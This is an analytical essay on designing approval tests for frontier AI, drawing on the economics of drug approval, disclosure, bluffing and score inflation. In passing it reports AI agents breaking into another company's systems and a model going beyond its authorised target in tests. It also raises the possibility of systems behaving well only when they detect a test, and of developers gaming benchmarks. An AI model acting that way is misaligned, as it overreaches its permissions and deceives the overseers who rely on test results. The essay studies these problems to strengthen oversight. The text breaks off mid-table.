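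In the first regime, the company decides when to stop research and makes one take-it-or-leave-it request for approval, roughly as drug makers could in the early twentieth century. If research is free and instant, the outcome is the same as in the prosecutor's investigation, and the evaluator refuses no good drugs but approves too many bad ones. In the second, the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could after 1938. In the third, the evaluator commits to a standard before research starts, which is how Henry and Ottaviani interpret the FDA's powers after 1962. If research is free and instant, the evaluator is then fully informed and makes no mistakes.

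Costs and delay can reverse that ranking. The evaluator does not pay for the research, so it demands too much of it, and companies abandon products that deserved more study. If research is costly enough, society is better off leaving the decision to the company.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that an evaluator who can commit to a standard should set it lower than one who can keep asking for more evidence. A lower standard is easier to reach, so companies continue research they would otherwise abandon. A verifier that commits to a threshold for AI therefore promises not to approve systems below it and not to ask for more once a developer has reached it.

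In the running case, the $10m for evidence is trivial beside $2bn, but the cost of delay may not be. If a model earns its money over a single year before a newer one replaces it, and the tests needed to reach 95% take three months, the benefits of safe releases fall by a quarter, from $2.1bn to about $1.6bn per submission. Subtracting $0.44bn for the unsafe systems that still get through leaves a gain of about $1.1bn, assuming that the delay does nothing to reduce harm. The stricter threshold remains better than the 80% one until testing takes more than nine months of the year. Because the possible harms are so large, a committed threshold is still worthwhile with delays that would rule it out for a less dangerous product.

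#### If the verifier runs its own check

When a system passes with exactly 80% confidence, a little more information is very valuable to the regulator. Suppose the regulator has its own $40m check, which clears every safe system and catches half of the unsafe ones. If developers kept using their 58% test, the check would save $1.05bn per submission before subtracting its cost.

But developers would stop running their own test. A system that passes the regulator's check is 82% likely to be safe even without other evidence, which is enough for approval, so a developer's own test could only hurt its chances. Society would still gain about $260m per submission after paying for the check, but that is a quarter of what the regulator might have expected. A weak public test can therefore partly replace the private testing it was meant to supplement.

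### Choosing not to know

In the persuasion model, the developer runs a test because the verifier would otherwise refuse approval. Once the verifier is willing to approve, new information can only hurt the developer.

Suppose existing evidence suggests a system is 85% likely to be safe, above the 80% threshold for approval. An optional $1m test never flags a safe system and catches half of unsafe ones. Since the system has a 15% chance of being unsafe, it has a 7.5% chance of failing the test, which would block its release. Passing would raise the verifier's confidence to 92%, but the developer gains nothing from that because the system would be approved without the test.

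The test therefore costs the developer 7.5% × $2bn = $150m in expected earnings, plus the $1m price of running it. It saves society 7.5% × $12bn = $900m. A developer that cares only about profit will not run it, almost entirely because of the lost earnings.

Liability could change that. If the developer expected to pay L after releasing an unsafe system, the test would be worth 7.5% × (L − $2bn) − $1m to it. This is positive once L is above about $2.01bn, which is 17% of the $12bn net cost to society, or 14% of the $14bn that other people lose, the figure a court would look at. Being liable for the full $14bn but caught only one time in seven would have about the same expected cost. A developer that expects to pay less than $2.01bn will prefer not to run the test.

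#### When disclosure rules reduce testing

Requiring developers to disclose whatever they find can backfire, as *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains. In the paper's model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes, and customers pay less for a product they think is riskier.

If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Customers are suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding bad results or never tested, so publishing nothing hurts it less than it would if every firm had tested. If disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests must publish whatever it learns. This makes testing less valuable to firms, so fewer of them test.

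Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to gather more, including more good news that helps customers buy useful products. In the working-paper version (2006), they contrast this with an earlier model of Shavell's in which compulsory disclosure was always better. Sellers in that model captured the whole value of their products to customers, so they had the right incentive to test. The AI developer in the running case, by contrast, captures only $2bn of the $3bn benefit from a safe release and, without liability, bears none of the harm from an unsafe one.

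Suppose an approval rule applies to 800 systems, each 85% likely to be safe, and the developers of 200 of them run the $1m test anyway, perhaps because it also finds ordinary bugs. About 30 of those 200 systems are unsafe, and the test catches 15.

If disclosure is voluntary, the 15 developers with bad test results and the 600 that never tested all keep quiet. Of these 615 developers, 510 (83%) have safe systems. This share is still above the threshold, so the verifier approves them all. If disclosure is compulsory, a developer benefits from testing only if it expects to gain more than $151m from fixing the bugs the test finds. Nearly all developers skip the test, and the verifier approves 800 untested systems. Developers release all 120 unsafe systems under both rules.

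The result depends on how many developers test. If 400 had tested, only 79% of the silent developers would have had safe systems, and the verifier should have refused them all. Developers would then have needed a good test result to get approval, so testing would have been worthwhile.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI approvals than for ordinary products. Below the approval threshold, a developer will test whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory, because it has no approval to lose. Above the threshold, good news does not change the approval decision, so the public gains little from hearing more of it. The main benefit of secrecy is that a developer might fix the problems it finds, but the 15 developers in the example have no financial reason to do that unless someone can sue them.

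### Evidence from drugs and AI benchmarks

Drug companies seem to follow this pattern, spending more on testing before approval, when a good result wins a market, than on monitoring afterwards, when a bad result can lose one. Polinsky and Shavell cite estimates that drug and biotechnology companies spent $51.3bn on research and development in 2005, most of it on testing products, and that the twenty largest drug makers spent $800m on monitoring safety after approval in 2003. The figures cover different years and groups of companies, though, and trials would cost more than monitoring even without these incentives.

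Kamenica and Gentzkow model a lobbyist trying to influence a politician who can adjust policy by any amount. In the model, the lobbyist commissions either a fully revealing study or none at all. They are therefore puzzled that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent studies do. As possible explanations, they suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that companies may distort results afterwards, or that real incentives may differ from those in the model.

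Approval fits the last explanation, because the verifier's decision is yes or no. In the running example, 87.5% of systems pass the developer's test and 70% would pass a perfect independent one, a gap of 17.5 points even though no one is dishonest. But a gap between sponsored and independent results could also arise because drug companies hide failures or pay for trials of the drugs they have most reason to believe in, so it doesn't prove that the tests were slanted.

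AI developers have a lot of choice over test conditions, which can greatly affect scores. For example, the recent benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness (the software that connects the model to the games) and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and each model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The amount of reasoning the model was set to do also mattered:

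| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already argued for different conditions in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solve all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure and described the benchmark as saturated.

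Both results are legitimate, and they measure different things. ARC Prize says it will report both from now on, with labels, but others can repeat the results without the labels. One widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web itself had printed, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

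Developers want a high score on ARC-AGI-3 because it measures ability, but they want a low score on a test of whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a network. Inability is the first kind of safety argument that Clymer and colleagues expect developers to use, and the table shows how easy it could be to find evidence for it. A developer that wanted Astra to look incapable could have truthfully reported a score of 17.5%. A verifier needs the result obtained under the conditions that customers, or people who steal the model, would use, which here is probably closer to the Provider Adapter result.

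Developers also design tests of safety itself. OpenAI built one in 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that Astra never did. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether Astra had those safeguards during the test.

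A test that one model fails half the time clearly provides some information, but a verifier would also need to know how often a model that oversteps in real use would behave well in the test. A score of 0% does not show that. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for applying economic models of testing to AI more often, but warns that evaluating AI may differ from other kinds of evaluation.

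### Narrowing the developer's choice

#### Registration in advance

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major biomedical journals will not consider a randomised trial unless its sponsor registered it before enrolling any patients, and that drug companies must submit trial designs to the FDA in advance. An AI developer could similarly register the harness, reasoning setting, tools and testers' time budget before testing. Registration would stop the developer from running the Astra test ten ways and reporting the most convenient score, and would limit repeated private attempts.

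Registration alone does not prevent a slanted design. The developer could register its 58% test, run it exactly as described and win approval for 87.5% of systems. Registration helps much more if the verifier can reject the design before anyone knows the result, because the developer then cannot easily claim that the verifier is changing its standards to block the product.

#### Tests fixed by the verifier

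If the verifier chooses the test, the developer can't tune it. Suppose the verifier requires a test that passes every safe system and 10% of unsafe ones. A system that passes is then 96% likely to be safe, and society gains about $1.74bn per submission. Even a verifier that cannot commit to a high threshold gets this benefit, because the developer has no weaker test to offer.

The objection to fixed tests is that they become outdated, and judging by ARC-AGI-3, this can happen within months. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. A threshold written into a rule around then would have been out of date by September. ARC Prize says its benchmarks have to advance as AI does.

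Fixed tests can also be too narrow from the start. Polinsky and Shavell give examples from US product rules. Bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but need not test them with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but do not have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

In the running case, each one-point rise in the percentage of unsafe systems that pass the required test costs society $36m per submission (0.3 × 1% × $12bn). The test becomes worthless once 58% of unsafe systems pass it. If ten systems a year are submitted, spending $100m a year to renew the test is worthwhile if it keeps that percentage 0.3 points lower. The risk that the test becomes outdated is therefore a good reason to fund the people who write the tests rather than to let developers choose them.

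A verifier could also set the required accuracy and let developers design tests to meet it. For example, a developer might have to show that its test misses no more than 12% of a set of deliberately unsafe specimens. This approach uses the developer's knowledge of its own system and does not tie the rule to one benchmark. The drawback is that somebody has to build the specimens, and the developer should not be the one to choose them.

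#### A duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that requiring both testing and disclosure removes the conflict they describe, because a developer that must test cannot avoid bad results by choosing not to. In the example of the 800 systems, requiring every developer to run the $1m test and publish the result would block 60 of the 120 unsafe systems and save society $720bn, at a testing cost of $800m.

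The duty would be worth having even with a less reliable test. If the test wrongly blocked 5% of safe systems, the lost benefits would be about $128m per system, compared with the $900m saved.

The regulator's knowledge limits such a duty. A regulator cannot require a test it does not know about, and the developer's staff may be the only people who know where a new system is likely to fail. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about product testing in general. The regulator must also be able to find out what a developer learned. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least some of the time, because it can demand testimony under oath and issue subpoenas.

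Developers would be more willing to run tests if they could repair a system that failed. Suppose that after a bad result on the $1m test, the developer could make the system safe with a $100m repair instead of cancelling the release. The developer's expected cost of testing would fall from $151m to $8.5m. Testing would be worthwhile even if the developer expected to pay only $113m after an unsafe release, which is less than 1% of the harm to others. The developer might repair only what the test measures, so the verifier should check the repaired system with a different test.

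#### Liability

Liability can lead developers to run tests that a regulator does not know about. If a developer were strictly liable for all the harm its systems caused, the optional test would be worth 7.5% × ($14bn − $2bn) = $900m to it before the $1m cost, the same as its worth to society. The developer would therefore look for such tests without being told to. Polinsky and Shavell find that disclosure rules make no difference under strict liability, since customers who will be fully compensated do not need to know the risk.

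Under negligence, a developer pays only if it was careless, so its incentive to test depends on what courts count as careless. If they punish only developers that knew about a danger, a developer that skips the test earns its $2bn and owes nothing, while one that runs the test and finds a danger must either give up the release or risk a lawsuit. If courts also punish developers for not running a test that a careful developer would have run, skipping it becomes expensive.

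In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He notes that evidence of what a developer knew could justify punitive damages. Because society relies on developers to discover those risks, he considers liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and calls for regulation before release.

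Lawsuits bring out some evidence about how much developers test. Ramakrishnan describes a suit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, which alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. This is only an allegation, but decisions about how much to test rarely become public in any other way. He also points to research suggesting that the damage litigation does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses.

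Liability is least reliable for the worst harms, because a developer cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but one disaster would do $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer goes bankrupt after either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to pick the safer one, because a court might then find that it was not careless and owes nothing.

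A developer that would go bankrupt in any catastrophe has little reason to pay for a test that slightly reduces the damage, even under strict liability. It has a strong reason to run a test if doing so could save it from being found liable. A drafter can create that incentive by listing required tests and providing that skipping one counts as negligence. The law should not treat passing them as a complete defence, or developers will have no reason to look for dangers the list doesn't cover.

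## Predicting when developers will bluff or inflate results

A developer bluffs when it applies for approval of a system it knows to be unsafe, hoping that it passes. It can do this even if it runs every test the regulator requires. Economists who study drug approval have worked out when bluffing is profitable. This depends on what the developer spends and earns, regardless of how dangerous the system is.

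### When a bluff pays

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models a company that knows whether its product is any good and a regulator that does not. The regulator announces which test results it will accept, and the company then decides whether to pay for the test. Suppose the test costs C, approval is worth R to the company, and a bad product passes by luck with probability α. A company with a bad product expects to make αR − C, so it stays away if

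α < C / R

In words, the chance of false approval must be smaller than the cost of testing divided by the profit from approval.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a drug trial that costs $10m. An effective drug passes 80% of the time and an ineffective one 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100m, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5m by running the trial, so only effective drugs reach the regulator. If approval is worth $1bn, the same company expects to gain $40m, so it applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are then ineffective, even though the test is as accurate as before. Cutting the pass rate for ineffective drugs to 0.5% would turn the $40m gain into a $5m loss and keep those drugs out.

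In the running example, the developer spends $10m on evidence and earns $2bn from release. If the test passes 5% of unsafe systems, a developer that bluffs by submitting an unsafe system can expect to gain 0.05 × $2bn − $10m = $90m. Bluffing becomes unprofitable only when the false-approval rate falls below $10m / $2bn, or 0.5%.

That calculation doesn't use the $12bn of harm or the 70% share of safe systems. The approval threshold balances wrongly approving unsafe systems against wrongly rejecting safe ones, while the cost-to-profit rule is meant to deter developers from submitting unsafe systems. If the rule works perfectly, nobody submits an unsafe system, so the test never catches one.

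### How strict is too strict

A rule that deters every bluffer can still be a bad rule, because a stricter test usually fails more safe systems too. The test in the drug example passes 80% of good products and 5% of bad ones. If an AI safety test had the same pass rates and its results followed a bell curve, lowering the pass rate for unsafe systems to 0.5% without collecting more data would cut the pass rate for safe systems from 80% to about 46%.

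If the pool of systems stays at 70% safe, the looser test is better. It is worth $1.5bn to society per system in the pool, after counting the unsafe systems that get through, while the stricter test is worth just under $1bn. The stricter test is better only when unsafe systems outnumber safe ones by more than about 1.7 to 1.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, proves in general that a regulator with some idea of how many applicants are good should always set a lower standard of proof than the one that deters every bluffer. The more pessimistic the regulator is about applicants, the closer its best standard is to the fully deterrent one. Tetenov thinks pessimism is often reasonable, since anyone could invent thousands of worthless school reforms and would if testing them were profitable.

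Frontier models cost too much to train for anyone to submit thousands of bad ones. But a developer can cheaply turn one model into dozens of variants, so a verifier should worry more if each variant counts as a new application.

Collecting more evidence avoids most of this conflict. With 1.9 times as much data, the test in the example would pass 80% of safe systems and only 0.5% of unsafe ones. It would cost $19m instead of $10m, which is still small compared with the $2bn, and the extra cost itself makes bluffing less attractive. The verifier may still have to require the larger test. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), companies choose the size of their own trials, and the regulator's error rates change steadily as it tightens its standard only within certain ranges.

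### Developers who are unsure

Few developers know for certain that their system is unsafe, and the 0.5% limit does little to deter those who are almost certain. Suppose unsafe systems pass 0.4% of the time and safe ones always pass. A developer that is sure its system is unsafe expects to lose $2m, so it does not apply. One that is 99.8% sure expects to gain $2m, because the 0.2% chance that its system is safe adds $4m to its expected profit. If such a developer applies and passes, the system is still about 67% likely to be unsafe.

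A stricter limit fixes this. A developer applies only if its overall chance of approval is at least C/R, since otherwise it would expect to lose money. The chance that its system is unsafe and passes anyway is at most α, so the probability that an approved system is unsafe is at most α divided by C/R. For every approved system to be at least 80% likely to be safe, whatever the developer privately believes, the verifier must set α no higher than a fifth of C/R. Here C/R is 0.5%, so the limit is 0.1%.

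*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) derives bounds of this kind for risk-averse companies that are unsure what approval will earn them. When a company applies, the regulator can infer a limit on how much the company doubts its own product. Risk aversion helps the regulator because a bet that pays off once in 250 tries is less attractive to a company that would feel the loss of $10m than to one that cares only about average returns. A developer with $2bn at stake, however, probably would not feel that loss much.

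Tetenov finds a case where even the deterrent rule fails. His proof for unsure applicants assumes that their profit does not rise faster and faster as the product gets better. In his counterexample, the applicant is 90% sure its product is harmful, but would earn ten times as much from a very good product as from a neutral one. The applicant still applies, and the regulator loses on average. AI developers' profits may well follow this pattern, since a hit model can earn many times what a mediocre one does.

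### Paying for evidence with permission

In the models so far, approval is all or nothing. Bates and colleagues instead consider a regulator that grants a licence capping how much the developer can earn, with a higher cap for better evidence. This deters developers of unsafe systems from bluffing if the licence they would get is worth, on average, no more than the cost of the test.

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, so a high score is evidence of safety. An unsafe system has at most a 1 in 200 chance of scoring 200 or more, because otherwise its average would be above 1.

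Bates and colleagues prove that a contract deters bluffing exactly when the licence is worth the cost of the test multiplied by an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 for any unsafe system. If the test costs $10m and the licence is worth $10m times an e-value, an unsafe system's licence is worth at most $10m on average, which is what the developer paid. Conversely, if every unsafe system's licence is worth at most $10m on average, dividing the licence's value by $10m gives an e-value, because the result averages at most 1.

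For the running case, one such scheme could look like this:

| Test result | Chance if the system is unsafe | E-value | Licence to earn up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pass | 0.25% | 200 | $2bn |
| Weak pass | 5% | 10 | $100m |
| Fail | 94.75% | 0 | nothing |

An unsafe system's e-value averages 0.0025 × 200 + 0.05 × 10 = 1, so its developer breaks even at best.

This approach is practical because the regulator needs to know only what the test cost, not what the product would earn. The regulator can offer every contract that passes the e-value check and let the developer choose. A developer that expects to earn $200m would pick a test with a 5% false-approval rate, and one that expects $2bn would pick 0.5%, because those choices give each the best chance of a licence large enough to be useful. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a menu of contracts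 likewise leads applicants to reveal private information through their choice. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) adds a requirement that the developer state its claimed effect size before the experiment starts.

The scheme fits AI less well than drugs, because a cap on earnings is not a cap on harm. An ineffective drug with a small licence reaches few patients. An unsafe AI system with a $100m licence could still do the full $12bn of harm if a single customer used it for an attack or somebody stole its weights. The weak pass in the table is therefore sensible only for systems whose harm grows with their sales. (E-values from successive tests can also multiply, which makes them useful for widening permission over time.)

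### The rule at larger and smaller scales

To deter bluffing, the false-approval rate must be much lower for the AI system in the running case than for an ordinary drug. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) uses an average cost of $119.2m for a late-stage drug trial and an average value of $802m for an approval, so a false-approval rate of up to 14.9% would deter bluffing. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, which sell 5.5 times as much, the limit is 2.7%. The limit for the AI system is 0.5%, and it would be 0.05% for a model that earned $20bn after the same $10m of testing.

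Bates and colleagues check whether US drug rules meet the condition. They assume that a bluffer would run cheap trials costing $50m in total, and calculate what a company would gain on average by submitting a placebo:

| Simplified approval route | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1bn | Approval worth $10bn | Approval worth $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
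| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The third route is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial succeeded and another did not. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the table leaves out lawsuits, sceptical insurers and damage to a company's reputation, which make bluffing less attractive.

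Applying the rule to a real AI model would require estimating R, the extra profit that depends on this approval. That may be far less than the company's revenue, because a developer whose new model is refused can keep selling the old one. R also counts only the profit an *unsafe* system would earn once approved. If regulators would discover the danger and withdraw the system after it had earned $500m, the limit would rise from 0.5% to 2%, so good monitoring after release allows a looser approval test.

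Nobody can calculate the false-approval rate of an AI safety test, which is how often an unsafe system would pass. In drug trials, patients are assigned to the drug or the placebo at random, which lets statisticians calculate how often a useless drug would pass by luck. Checking a safety test against the 0.5% limit would take about 600 deliberately unsafe systems, and checking it against the 0.1% limit would take nearly 3,000.

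The verifier can instead require each applicant to post a bond and forfeit it if its system fails the test. If the test misses 5% of unsafe systems, a $95m bond is enough to make bluffing unprofitable. If it misses 12%, the bond would have to be about $262m, though checking that miss rate takes only 23 deliberately unsafe systems. A developer whose safe system is certain to pass gets the money back. But if safe systems fail 20% of the time, the $95m bond costs their developers $19m on average, which they could afford for a $2bn product but not for a $12m one.

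### Trying again until something passes

A bluffing developer is much more likely to pass if it can repeat the test and report only the best result. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). At 0.5% per attempt, it is still about 10%. The bluffer's chance is highest when attempts are independent, since a system that fails because of a fixed trait will fail every time.

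Whether this undermines the cost-to-profit rule depends on how much each further attempt costs. Tetenov points out that if one attempt loses money on average, many attempts do too, provided the applicant pays the full cost of each. In the running case, a bluffer facing a 0.5% test would spend up to $200m on 20 attempts for an expected payoff of $191m. But rerunning an AI test may cost very little. If the first attempt costs $10m and each repeat costs $100,000, the same 20 attempts cost about $12m, and the bluffer expects to gain about $179m.

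*A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, reaches a similar conclusion about when regulators should correct for multiple tests. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is necessary. If all costs are fixed, the regulator should limit the error rate across the whole set. For 20 cheap attempts, that means a false-approval rate of about 0.025% for each one instead of 0.5%.

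A verifier could also charge $10m for each new attempt. This would restore the deterrent but, unlike a limit of one attempt, would still let the developer of a safe system try again after an unlucky failure.

#### Selective reporting on an AI leaderboard

AI developers have already tested models repeatedly in private when a good score would bring publicity. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by asking people to compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few favoured companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the study period.

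In the researchers' simulation, testing just 10 variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 100-point lead means winning nearly two votes in three. The researchers then entered several private variants on the real site and report that doing so can give a systematic advantage even when the models are identical or nearly so.

When a company builds ten different models and releases the best one, some of the gain can be real because the product is better. If the models are identical, the gain is entirely luck. Suppose a system's safety score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 runs will then average about 9 points above the system's true score.

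The evidence shows that large developers will use private attempts when the rules allow them, and that outsiders may not know the rules allow them. It doesn't show that anyone has hidden failed safety tests, because the ranking measured popularity and no regulator relied on it.

#### Hidden tests after a public one

A developer that registers one test can still run others in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models someone who commits to a public test and can then run more in secret and reveal only the results that help.

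Private testing with selective publication may do little damage when approval is a simple yes or no, because a developer whose public test has just cleared the threshold has nothing more to gain. It can do more damage when stronger evidence would earn a wider release. Suppose the public test leaves the verifier 50% sure that a system is safe, which is enough for a limited release, while a full release requires the verifier to be more than two-thirds sure. The developer can privately run a decisive test and publish it only if the system turns out to be safe. A verifier that expects this will take the absence of a published result as evidence that the system is unsafe, and may refuse even the limited release.

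Dai and colleagues find that the harm comes from the verifier not knowing how many hidden tests are possible. If the verifier knows the maximum is three, a developer can prove it is hiding nothing by running three more tests and showing every result. If the verifier doesn't know the maximum, the developer may lose credibility it could have used. Honest developers therefore benefit from a count of tests that outsiders can check.

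A legal duty to report results does not ensure that they are reported on time. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 drug trials whose sponsors had to submit results in 2018 and 2019. About 41% of the trials met the one-year deadline.

### Inflating the score

A developer could also inflate its results, for example by training a model to refuse questions worded like those in the test but still answer them when they are worded differently. Unlike a developer that bluffs and relies on luck, one that inflates spends money to get a better result.

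Suppose a safety test gives a score from 0 to 100, and a system is safe if its true score is 60 or more. A developer with $2bn at stake will spend up to that much on inflating its score if it needs to. If each point of inflation costs $100m, it can add up to 20 points, so with a pass mark of 60, every system with a true score between 40 and 60 will pass. If each point costs $10m, even a system with a true score of zero can reach 100 for $1bn, so the verifier learns nothing from a pass, wherever it sets the mark.

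#### Why honest developers would inflate too

The natural response is to raise the pass mark. If each extra point costs $100m, a mark of 80 lets every safe system through and keeps every unsafe one out. An unsafe system with a true score just below 60 would need more than 20 extra points, which would cost more than the $2bn it would earn, so its developer gives up. A safe system with a true score of 75 needs only 5, so its developer pays $500m and passes.

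However, some developers of safe systems must now inflate their results too. If the true scores of safe systems are spread evenly between 60 and 100, half of them fall below the new mark and need an average of 10 more points, which costs $1bn for each of these systems. Averaged over all submitted systems, that is $350m per system, out of the $2.1bn that a perfect test would be worth.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, prove that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. In their model, an applicant can secretly falsify what goes into a test, at a cost that rises with the size of the falsification, and they look for the test that best serves the decision-maker. Their leading example is car makers that installed software to reduce emissions only during official tests. An AI system that can tell when it is being tested could likewise behave better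 only during tests, without being instructed to. The best test always sets its passing standard above the required one and relies on applicants that meet the required standard to falsify their way up to the higher one, which they call "productive falsification". If applicants that met the required standard could instead pass without falsifying, some that fell just short would falsify their way in.

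Raising the mark stops working if inflation is too cheap. In the example, the mark cannot go above 100, so the largest possible gap is 40 points, which deters developers of unsafe systems only if each point of inflation costs at least $50m. At $40m per point, developers could afford 50 points, so one whose system had a true score of 59 could inflate it to 100 for $1.64bn and keep $360m.

Perez-Richet and Skreta conclude that, in this middle range, the test should pass some unsafe systems at random. A system that honestly scores 59 would pass 18% of the time. That chance is worth $360m to its developer, the same as the gain from inflating the score, so the developer has no reason to inflate. The test then fails 82% of such systems, all of which would otherwise have passed. When inflation is cheaper still, the test must also reject some systems with perfect scores, so that faking a perfect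 score is worth less.

A regulator could hardly defend knowingly releasing dangerous AI systems by lottery. The finding is more useful as a warning that when developers can easily inflate their results, no pass mark will separate safe systems from unsafe ones.

An earlier version of *Test Design under Falsification* notes that the best test for the decision-maker can be bad for society because of what applicants spend on falsifying results. In the running case, developers could have bought a lot of safety with that money. A verifier would do better to detect inflated results or make inflating them so expensive that developers do little of it.

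Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detecting falsification helps most when falsifying takes little effort or money, and that when it takes none, only detection can make the test informative. They suggest marking results down in proportion to the falsification found. If a model scores 85 on questions its developer has seen and 65 on new ones of equal difficulty, a verifier could take the 20-point gap as a sign of inflation and rely on the 65.

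### What would make results harder to fake

#### Fresh questions and one official run

Held-out tests, whose questions the developer has never seen, make it more expensive to inflate a score. A developer can't train on the test itself, so it has to improve the system's behaviour on everything the test might ask, which is closer to making the system safe. If this raised the cost of inflating a score by one point from $10m to $100m, a previously worthless score would perfectly separate safe systems from unsafe ones at a pass mark of 80. That would be worth about $1.75bn per submission, after subtracting what developers of safe systems still spend on inflation, so a verifier can afford to write new questions for every applicant.

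Running a held-out test once also removes most of the advantage of private attempts. If a developer tests 20 identical copies of a model in private and picks the highest scorer, that copy is no more likely than the others to do well on new questions. Its chance of a false pass on the official run is 5%, whereas reporting the best of the 20 private results would raise the chance to 64%.

The protection weakens with use, because a developer learns something about the questions from every score it receives, and a test that many companies have taken is no longer secret. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is any good, so a verifier could publish the old questions each time it replaces them.

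#### Counting attempts

Counting attempts is easy if the tests run on the verifier's own computers, because every attempt leaves a record. It works less well when developers run tests on their own computers. A verifier can't count rehearsals on a developer's own imitation of the official test, and a developer could reasonably object to counting them because rehearsing is how engineers find faults. The count should therefore cover official tests and any result that the developer wants to use as evidence. A developer that submits a score would have to submit every other run of the same test on the same model and its close variants. People will disagree about which variants are close enough, but if variants were left out, a developer could reset the count by making a trivial change to the model.

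#### Auditors whom the developer does not pay

Fresh questions and honest counts are useless if the person reporting the results wants to please the developer. An auditor that expects $5m a year from a developer for ten years could lose $50m by failing the developer's system. If spot checks expose one false report in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $500m to deter the auditor from lying. Few auditors could afford that, so it is much easier to remove the $50m incentive to pass the system.

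The best evidence for making auditors independent of the firms they check comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised trial in which some plants kept this system. For the others, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.

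Auditors under the old system often reported that plants met the pollution standard when they did not. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

That last result matters for a proof-of-safety requirement because honest reporting changed what the plants did as well as what the regulator knew. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the central pool alone. A requirement that copied only the cheapest part of the trial might achieve much less.

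The Gujarat engineers could check an auditor's report by taking their own readings from the same chimney. A second team can rerun a safety test on an AI model and catch an auditor who misreported the score, but it cannot measure the system's true safety and so cannot catch a test that was too weak. Independent pay protects against misreported scores but does little about weak tests, so the verifier should choose both the auditor and the test questions.

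## Predicting which safe systems will be held back

Stricter rules to counter weak tests, bluffing and inflated scores also keep some safe systems from the public. The developer of a safe system may apply and fail, never apply, or win approval later than it would have released the system without the rules.

In the running case, a safe release is worth $3bn and 70% of systems are safe. A few more assumptions put a price on each loss:

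| Loss | Assumption | Average cost per system | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
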